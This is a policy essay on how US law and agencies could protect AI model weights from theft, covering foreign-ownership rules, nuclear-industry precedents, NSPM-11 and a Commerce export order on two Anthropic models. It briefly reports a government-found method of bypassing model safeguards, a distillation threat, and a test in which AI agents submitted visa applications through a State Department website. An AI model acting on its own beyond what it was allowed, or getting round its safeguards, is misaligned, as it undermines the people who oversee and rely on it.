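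According to the U.S. Army's *FOCI Mitigation Instruments*, a security control agreement puts no limits on the secrets the company can see. But under a special security agreement, the company may first need consent from the agency that controls the information, and the Information Security Oversight Office lists Restricted Data among the kinds that require this. A proxy agreement leaves the owner with the profits but little say over how the company earns them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the owner gives up "most ownership rights" to the approved citizens.

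These arrangements mostly restrict formal power. A director whom the company excludes from classified meetings can still vote on budgets, and an investor can still refuse to invest in the next funding round unless managers do what it wants.

### A centrifuge company and a reactor maker

Centrus Energy enriches uranium in gas centrifuges at Piketon, Ohio. It is the publicly traded successor to a government enrichment corporation that Congress privatized in the 1990s. DOE developed much of the centrifuge technology and licensed it to the company in 2006 in return for royalties. Centrus therefore works with Restricted Data that the government had classified before the company existed. It leases the site from DOE, which also pays for much of the work there.

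A special statute bars the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) from licensing Centrus if foreigners own, control or dominate it. To protect itself, the company has a charter that lets it buy back shares if foreign holdings pass certain levels, in some cases for less than their market price. An AI developer could add a similar clause to its charter without government permission, but it would need its existing investors' agreement and might have trouble finding new investors abroad.

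The NRC has its own rules for clearing the companies it licenses, in the eCFR's *Facility Security Clearance and Safeguarding of National Security Information and Restricted Data*. Besides the size of a foreign holding, the NRC considers the foreign intelligence threat, the sensitivity of the information, the company's record of obeying the law, and any security agreements with the foreign country, according to the copy of the rule on CustomsMobile.

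That flexibility explains why some enrichment companies have foreign owners. Urenco USA runs a large plant in New Mexico, although its parent belongs to the British and Dutch governments and two German utilities. Those countries signed an agreement with the United States in 1992 to protect the technology. Global Laser Enrichment, which is developing the SILEX process, has belonged to Silex Systems of Australia and Cameco of Canada since 2021. The governments of Australia and the United States had agreed how to share and protect the classified information. Such an agreement would be much harder to find for an AI developer's investors from the Persian Gulf.

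BWX Technologies is a better test of what the government can do without owning the plants. The company owns its factory in Lynchburg and a second plant in Erwin, Tennessee, where a subsidiary prepares naval fuel, but the highly enriched uranium it works with belongs to the government. About four-fifths of the company's 2024 revenue came from its government business.

The NRC licenses both of the company's plants and sets the rules for protecting the uranium. Naval Reactors, a joint office of DOE and the Navy, controls the information about the reactors, including some that isn't classified. Under the eCFR's *Supplement to this rule*, every contract that gives a company access to this information must require it to follow the Navy's security instruction. The company can't process the classified information on its own computers unless Naval Reactors agrees.

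The guards at the Lynchburg and Erwin plants work for private employers, but the NRC sets the standards for their training and weapons and sends teams to stage mock attacks. Under NRC rules, guards are to use deadly force if they reasonably believe it necessary to defend themselves or others, or where federal or state law otherwise allows it. Unlike DOE guards, they have no express federal authority to shoot a fleeing thief to recover the uranium.

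The NRC's guard requirements depend mainly on how useful the uranium would be in a bomb. Centrus enriches some of its product to just under 20 percent, well below the level at Lynchburg. For that material, the general rule requires only one watchman per shift who can assess an intrusion and respond, though the NRC can require more in a particular license. Stolen centrifuge designs might help a foreign country more than a few kilograms of that uranium would, but the rules for armed guards are based on the uranium, so they would not apply to model weights.

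### An AI developer with foreign investors

Tamarack is a hypothetical AI developer in San Francisco. A fund owned by a Gulf government has 8 percent of its voting stock and no right to appoint a director. A Japanese investor has 12 percent and appoints one of its nine directors. The chief executive is American, the chief scientist is Canadian, and almost half the researchers are not US citizens. Such a company is plausible, since OpenAI's investors include SoftBank of Japan and MGX of Abu Dhabi. The Defense Department wants Tamarack to adapt a model using classified records of military supplies, so it sponsors the company for a clearance.

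Tamarack's ownership is probably manageable. A board resolution might be enough for the fund alone, but because the Japanese investor has a director on the board, Tamarack would need a security control agreement, which could cover both shareholders. Tamarack would add an outside director with a security clearance and keep both investors out of the classified work. DCSA could ask for more if the fund had other influence over the company, for example as a major customer or lender.

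Tamarack would find it easier to put the government work into a subsidiary than to clear the whole company. DCSA would consider the parent and the subsidiary separately. If it decided that the parent also needed a clearance, that clearance would have to be at least as high as the subsidiary's. If it decided that the parent didn't need one, the parent's board could formally give up access to classified information. The subsidiary could have its own cleared president, forty engineers who are citizens, and a locked suite in Virginia with computers cut off from the internet.

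The Canadian chief scientist could keep working on the company's commercial models, including the one that the subsidiary adapts. She couldn't see the military records or the conversations in which the adapted model used them. If that model started making strange mistakes, the people who understood it best might not be allowed to see the mistakes. The subsidiary could describe the problem in unclassified terms, or Tamarack could train some of the cleared engineers well enough to fix it themselves.

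None of this would make Tamarack's commercial weights classified. A facility clearance makes a company eligible for access to government secrets, but it doesn't classify the company's own information. An official could classify the version adapted for the government, but not the original, which Tamarack had already trained with its own money.

The executive order on classification defines control as the authority of the agency that originated information to regulate access to it. The Defense Department didn't originate Tamarack's model, so by that definition it didn't gain control of the weights by receiving a copy. The subsidiary would have to guard the copy on its classified computers as strictly as everything else there, while the same weights sat on commercial servers in California under whatever security Tamarack chose. If an engineer in San Francisco sold the weights from those servers,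 prosecutors would have to rely on trade secret law.

The government may soon examine foreign ownership even where a contract involves no classified information. In May 2026 the Defense Department proposed to review the owners of contractors and subcontractors with unclassified contracts worth more than $5 million, according to Covington's *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026). The department expects the rule to cover nearly 40,000 companies. If officials had concerns about a company's owners, the company would have to agree to protective measures and put them in place within 90 days of the award. Contracts for commercial products would be exempt unless a senior official decided that they posed a risk to national security or to "sensitive data, systems, or processes."

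A subscription to an AI model could well count as a commercial product, and that official could just as easily decide that it posed a risk. Covington notes that the proposal doesn't define the risk or name the official. If the rule applied, Tamarack would have to report changes in its ownership during the contract, which could be burdensome because it raises money every few months. But the rule would do little to protect the weights from anyone other than the owners.

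### Which AI developers have clearances

Outsiders can't easily find out which companies are cleared, because the government publishes no general list and federal regulations forbid companies from using their clearances for advertising or promotion. Companies may advertise jobs that require a personal clearance, however, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have done so. OpenAI also said that its cleared researchers would advise on the model at Los Alamos.

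Contractors' employees normally can't see classified information unless their employer has a facility clearance, so these are good signs, though not proof, that the two companies have one for at least part of their business. Some staff may have clearances through a laboratory or as individual consultants, and a job advertisement may describe work that the company only hopes to win. The evidence is better for Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which sell cloud services for classified government data and could hardly do so without clearances.

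Even a confirmed clearance would be weak evidence of how well a developer protects its commercial models, because it might cover only a few dozen people at one office and nobody who trains the next model.

### Few customers or many

BWX Technologies has one main customer, which supplies the uranium and pays for guarding it as part of the price. AI developers sell access to their models to millions of people, so rules designed for a business like BWX's may not work for them.

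A company's ability to keep its secrets depends more on what its customers receive than on how many it has. Urenco sells enrichment to many power companies, but those customers can learn almost nothing from the fuel about how its centrifuges work. AI customers don't receive the model's weights, which stay on the developer's servers, but they can collect the model's answers and use them to train an imitation. The developer can limit this by watching for suspicious accounts, but it can't stop it completely without also stopping sales.

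A bigger problem is that a developer serving millions of people keeps copies of its model's weights in many data centers, some of which belong to other companies or are in other countries. The NRC can stage mock attacks on two naval fuel plants, but an agency that applied similar rules to every building with a copy of a popular model would need far more inspectors, and the developer would need far more guards.

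Following these security rules also costs money. The Navy can't buy its reactors from a cheaper company with worse security, but people who use a chatbot can switch to a rival in a minute, so a developer that accepted the costs alone would lose business to competitors that didn't. This is a good argument for applying any such rules to all the leading developers at once instead of expecting a single company to volunteer.

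I don't think the objection applies to unreleased models or to the methods used to train them. Customers don't need access to either, and a few hundred people in one or two buildings might be enough to work on them, which is closer to the situation at Lynchburg. A developer could keep its newest model in those buildings and sell older ones from ordinary data centers. Delaying the release would lose it some income, and once the new model was released, its weights would be on the same ordinary servers as the older ones.

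## What the government can lend to or impose on an AI developer it does not own

Most of an AI developer's secrets fall outside any classified contract, but the government can still affect how well the company guards them, by offering help or by restricting what it does with its own models. On June 5, 2026, President Trump told agencies to offer AI companies help with security. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered one of those companies, Anthropic, to keep its two most advanced models away from foreigners.

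### Help for willing companies

The offer is in section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is mainly about how the military and intelligence agencies should use AI. The section gave the Defense Department, DOE, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the country's most advanced AI. One threat it names is malicious distillation, in which a rival trains an imitation of a model on that model's answers.

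The agencies may share intelligence about threats, stage mock attacks with the company, and help it vet staff and protect data centers. They may work with the company on security research "that the private sector cannot undertake alone." They may also give it the kind of technical support defense contractors get, such as the NSA's free service that blocks connections to known malicious sites.

A company can't get some of this help through its own contracts. For example, an agency could check an applicant against intelligence files, or warn the company about someone like Paul Hale, the engineer who agreed to sell secrets in Lisbon. But the partnerships only "may include" such help, so an agency could comply by giving an occasional briefing. Section 4(c) also doesn't name the FBI, which would have the report on Hale.

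The deadline fell on October 3. The memorandum doesn't require the agencies to publish what they set up, and it is unclear which companies, if any, have joined. The memorandum provides no money of its own and creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that gets no help can't sue.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) also describes the partnerships as an offer to willing companies. Some may hesitate, because the same memorandum tells agencies to cancel contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One policy is that no supplier should be able to disable an AI system that the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's approval. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says that many people see the cancellation rule as a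 response to the Pentagon's legal battle over limits on how the government may use a company's AI. A developer in a similar dispute might be reluctant to accept the Pentagon's help in choosing its engineers.

The privacy group EPIC raises a different objection in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), which says the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. That criticism is mostly about how agencies will use AI, but vetting raises a privacy problem too. If intelligence agencies advise private employers on vetting, people who never applied for a government job could lose work because of files they can't see.

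Supporters think the risk of theft justifies government help. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, argues that the real danger is the theft of unreleased models.

### What a presidential memorandum cannot do

The president can give orders to agencies because they are part of the executive branch. He can't create a crime by memorandum, since only Congress can make something a federal crime. He also can't set aside a state's employment law this way. Federal statutes and the regulations agencies issue under them override conflicting state laws, but a president's instructions do so only if Congress or the Constitution gave him that power.

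The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had issued a memorandum telling state courts to carry out an international court's ruling on Mexican prisoners. The Court held that Texas did not have to obey the memorandum.

California's rules on background reports still apply to a company that accepts federal help. A Just Security article suggests that the government could keep sensitive findings to itself and give the company only a recommendation about access. A spy who applied would then learn much less about what investigators knew.

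Suppose an agency advises the San Francisco developer not to let Lin, the computer scientist from Wuhan, near its model weights, and gives no reason. Title VII's national security exemption covers requirements imposed under a federal security program, but the agency has only made a recommendation. If the developer followed the advice and Lin sued for national-origin discrimination, the developer would have to defend a decision it couldn't explain. The agency would also need a legal basis for telling the developer anything about her. With some exceptions, the Privacy Act of 1974 bars an agency from disclosing records about a citizen or permanent resident without that person's written consent. The developer could ask applicants for that consent.

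### Nevo's plan for a national program

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a much larger program, led by the National Security Council and the White House science office over two to three years. He argues that companies won't do enough by themselves because they bear only part of the harm if a foreign government steals or sabotages their models, and because spending heavily on security may put them behind competitors that don't. He wants the country to have the necessary tools ready, even if companies don't use all of them immediately.

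The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency would design a process for screening staff. Nevo says this may require exceptions to employment law, and cites the rules for nuclear power plants as a precedent. The intelligence agencies would look specifically for plots against AI systems, and would speed up clearances for key people at the companies so that those people could read warnings about the plots. The government would also release or license some of its technology for protecting hardware from tampering, which it has sometimes refused to share.

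Nevo proposes that every three months the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA try to break into important AI systems, using software flaws unknown to the makers, physical break-ins, deception and an ordinary employee's login. Private security testers can't fully imitate a foreign intelligence service, so these exercises could find weaknesses that companies would otherwise miss. A developer could consent to an attack on its own systems, but its cloud supplier would have to consent to a break-in at the supplier's building. Nevo would also require companies to fix critical problems quickly, which goes beyond voluntary help.

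The most expensive part is a secure data center. Nevo thinks no existing site can both make full use of the most advanced AI and protect it from the most capable states. He would begin with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that could run finished models but not train new ones from scratch. If a developer discovered after training that a model was dangerous to leave elsewhere, it could move the model to one of these sites. The full-scale data centers would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them through partnerships like those at DOE's laboratories.

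The pilot sites seem the best place to start, because the government could build them without first deciding who should own the whole industry's computers. However, spies could have copied a model before it arrived at a site. Memorandum 11 calls for a plan for high-security AI computing facilities, but these are for the national security agencies, and Congress would have to fund them.

### The order to Anthropic

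On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company needed a license to export or reexport the models, or to transfer them within a foreign country. This included giving access to any foreign person anywhere in the world, even an Anthropic employee.

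The requirement applied "until further notice," and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) mentions that the government believed it had found a bypass method, presumably a way around the models' safeguards.

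Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its foreign employees lost access too. The company's other models stayed available.

The Commerce Department relaxed the order two weeks later, in a June 26 letter from Lutnick that let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a license to a list of companies and government agencies. The exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). The letter gave no details of Anthropic's promise to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, ending what Cyber Security News called an 18-day standoff (*U.S. Lifts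 Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). He said officials had evaluated the risk that the models would be diverted to a prohibited user.

Since the withdrawal covered only these two models, the department could still send a similar letter about the next one, or to another developer.

The order did little to protect the weights from theft. A license requirement doesn't specify how a company must guard its servers, and a foreign spy stealing a model would ignore the requirement.

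### Whether the Commerce Department had the power

The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license for something that may not usually require one. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows such letters, and the department has often used them to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. The department had never used one to control access to an AI model.

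Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* identifies two legal provisions in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets it require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries.

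The second provision seems a poor fit for a worldwide ban because the regulation names particular countries, but the letter covered a Canadian engineer working in San Francisco. Officials could reply that any foreign user might pass the model to a prohibited country, but an American user could do that too.

Critics also questioned the procedure. Six days after the order, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and notified the public, as the statute requires before identifying an emerging technology to control. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no review by other agencies and that the law didn't require one.

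Another dispute is whether using a model counts as an export. The Harvard Law Review raised this question about someone abroad who sends a prompt and gets a reply. The weights never leave Anthropic's servers. In several advisory opinions since 2009, the Commerce Department had treated selling computing power or access to software over the internet as a service, not an export of the software. Some answers could contain controlled technology, but that would justify controlling those answers, not the whole model. The government's argument was stronger for employees who could open the weights or the source code.

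No court resolved these questions before the department withdrew the order. The Act also exempts most export control decisions from the usual court review, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim or argue that officials exceeded their powers. A developer that sued could lose weeks of sales while waiting for a ruling, so it has a strong reason to negotiate instead.

Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described developers and their customers as concerned about the government's willingness to intervene. This uncertainty makes it hard for a hospital or bank to build a service on a model that might suddenly become unavailable.

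Defenders of the order can reasonably answer that the government sometimes has to act quickly. If officials had found a dangerous way around a model's safeguards, a months-long public comment period would have been useless. But the need for speed wouldn't explain why the order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, some of whom might have been able to fix the problem.

### Deemed exports and technology control plans

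The order applied in Anthropic's United States offices because of the deemed export rule. If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in California, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. Showing someone a file or explaining it aloud can be enough. Permanent residents and protected refugees don't count as foreign persons under this rule.

If Tamarack, the fictional developer with foreign investors, received the same letter, its Canadian chief scientist would need a license to keep working on the company's model, while citizens such as Lin and Hale could continue without one.

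Chipmakers, aerospace companies and universities have been subject to this rule for decades. They use technology control plans, which are written procedures for deciding who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. Commerce Department guidance lists six elements of such a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation.

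An AI developer would have to adapt the usual plan because a model can produce new controlled information when someone asks it a question. A log of who opened which drawing may be enough at an aerospace company, but Just Security recommends that AI developers record employees' questions to internal models and the models' responses. Most employees would never need to produce anything controlled, so the strictest rules could apply only to a small group, such as those who test whether a model can help design a weapon.

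A plan doesn't replace a license, and each license application covers only one person. It includes a résumé, which officials check for signs that the person might pass the technology on. While they decide, the company must keep that person away from the controlled work. Nationals of friendly countries can receive some controlled technology without a license, but Chinese nationals have no comparable exception. Under the stricter arms export rules, officials normally deny licenses for Chinese nationals, so a developer might have to exclude them from weapons-related tests.

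A company can adopt most of a technology control plan through its own contracts and policies, though discrimination law limits when it can exclude people based on citizenship. Before the June executive order on AI, administration officials suggested barring foreign employees from the most advanced models altogether, according to a report that Just Security cites. They dropped the idea after the industry objected.

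### Export control compared with classification

Both export control and classification restrict who may have information, but they exclude different people.

| | Classification by executive order | Restricted Data | Export control |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can cover | Information that the government owns, controls or produced, or had someone produce | Information on nuclear weapons and special nuclear material, whoever produced it | Private technology, if it is on a control list or in a letter to the company |
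| Who may receive it | Cleared people who need it for their work | Cleared people who need it for their work | Most people in the United States who are not foreign persons, and others with a license |
| How the holder must guard it | In approved rooms, safes and computers | In approved rooms, safes and computers | No general standard, though a license can set conditions |
| How long it lasts | Usually up to 25 years, with exceptions | Until the government declassifies it | Until the government lifts the control |

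Under the June order, Anthropic could have shown the weights of Mythos 5 to all its American employees, even those with no reason to see them, whereas a weapons laboratory can't show a warhead design to employees who have no reason to see it.

Publication generally ends an export control on unclassified technology, but a leaked government document remains classified even if anyone can read it online.

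An export control could still help prosecutors after a theft. If Hale described a controlled training method to his contact in Lisbon, he would be exporting it, and prosecutors could charge him under export law without proving that the method was a trade secret or that he meant to help a foreign government. But they would have to prove that he knew he was breaking the law. That might be hard if the only control were a private letter to his employer, because such a letter imposes the license requirement on the company that receives it.

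A published rule would make that kind of case easier. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued one that covered the weights of the most advanced unpublished models. In May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. This left individual letters as the quickest way to control a particular model, but a letter gives other developers and their employees much less warning of what the law forbids.

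### The Defense Production Act and secret patents

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to fill defense orders before its other orders. If officials decided that protecting an AI developer served national defense, they could move its order for secure servers ahead of others. They could also use federal money to help suppliers build more of these servers. Congress has to renew most of the Act periodically, so these powers can lapse.

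The Act also lets the government demand information it needs to carry out the Act, and someone who willfully refuses can face up to a year in prison. President Biden relied on this power in 2023 when he told developers of the largest models to report how they protected their weights. Such a report could show officials that too many engineers had access to the weights, but the Act doesn't clearly let officials order the company to reduce the number. The power to decide which customer gets a delivery first is quite different from a power to tell a company how to guard its own property.

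An invention secrecy order could, in theory, give a training method more protection. A developer that normally keeps its methods as trade secrets could apply to patent one and hope that a defense agency asks for such an order. The agency would have to conclude that publishing the patent would harm national security. The order would last up to a year, and the Patent Office could renew it.

While such an order is in force, anyone who knows about the order and willfully reveals the invention without permission can go to prison for up to two years. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the person wanted money or meant to help another country. An engineer who posted the method online because she thought everyone should have it could be guilty, even though federal trade secret law might not cover her.

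This doesn't seem to have been tried for an AI training method, and few developers would find it attractive. The company would need permission to share its own method and couldn't get its patent until the order ended, when the method might be obsolete. A student who invented the same method and knew nothing of the order could still publish it. The order also wouldn't cover a model's weights merely because the company had used the method to train the model.

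### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

A few months before the export order, the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the designation barred defense contractors from using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic sued, and the case was still unresolved in June.

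Congress wrote such powers mainly to keep sabotaged or insecure products out of government systems. Section 3252 of Title 10, for example, lets the Defense Department exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems if an adversary might use the supplier's products to spy on or disrupt those systems.

This designation doesn't make Anthropic's weights secret, punish anyone who steals them or require the company to guard them. It could make the weights harder to protect, because a company with no defense contracts may not qualify for the help that the Pentagon gives its contractors. Memorandum 11 partly addresses this problem. An agency that has to cancel a company's contracts for acting against the memorandum's policies can make exceptions for up to a year, including for sharing intelligence about threats.

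Critics of the administration see the designation as a warning about any power that lets officials choose among companies. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, told The Register that the new testing rules could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic's experience makes that fear reasonable. If a law let officials withhold protection from a developer they disliked, that developer's models would be easier to steal, harming both the company and the country.

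### Testing models and protecting them from theft

Many recent federal proposals use "security" to mean testing what a model can do. In an executive order of June 2, Trump asked developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before a wider release, though companies can refuse. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* explains that the NSA's director decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities.

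The order states that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing of new models, but ten days later the Commerce Department required a license for Anthropic's models under a different law.

Testing can show that a model would be especially useful to thieves for hacking, which is a good reason to guard it better, but testing doesn't make the model harder to steal. If the company gives testers a copy of the weights, somebody has to guard that copy too. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make testing mandatory, put DOE in charge of it, and let DOE demand the model weights. DOE has more experience than any AI company in keeping secrets from foreign governments, so its copy might well be safer than the developer's.

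Congress has addressed theft more directly through defense contracts. In the defense authorization act for 2026, it told the Defense Department to write physical and cybersecurity standards for the AI it buys, covering risks such as insider threats and model theft. The department can make these standards a condition of a sale, much as the Navy does with its reactor maker, but they wouldn't bind a developer that sells nothing to the military.

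The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which House members from both parties introduced in June 2025, would have the NSA write a guide to protecting advanced AI from foreign states. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled technology over the internet. Its supporters were mainly concerned about Chinese companies renting advanced chips, but the bill could also strengthen the government's claim that it may control access to a model. Any bill that doesn't become law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced.

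The administration is working on its own recommendations through the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials that Trump created in October. The administration now calls AI "super intelligence." *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. The group did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

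In Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*, Jay Clayton, the group's chairman and the Director of National Intelligence, cites the recorder at OpenAI as an example of how far people will go to spy, though he doesn't claim that a foreign government was behind it. The group's most specific plan so far is a system for AI companies to report incidents such as break-ins and failures of a model's safeguards. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the group is considering making such reports mandatory. Clayton's example of an incident was a test in which Anthropic's AI agents had submitted visa applications through a State Department website.

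In October the attorney general also set up a task force to coordinate the Justice Department's AI cases. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* notes that the task force includes the FBI and the National Security Division, which handles espionage cases, and will advise on new legislation. It could help prosecutors choose the right charge after a theft, but they can still charge only crimes that Congress has already enacted.

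On December 3 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors should judge the compliance programs of companies that develop or use AI. One of the task force's leaders urged companies to limit what their AI agents may do, monitor them as they work and accept independent testing. That advice mainly concerns harm a company's own systems might cause.

Mandatory incident reports could do more against theft. If a developer had to quickly report a network break-in to the government, officials could look for the same intruder at other companies and warn them. The first company would still have lost whatever the intruder copied.
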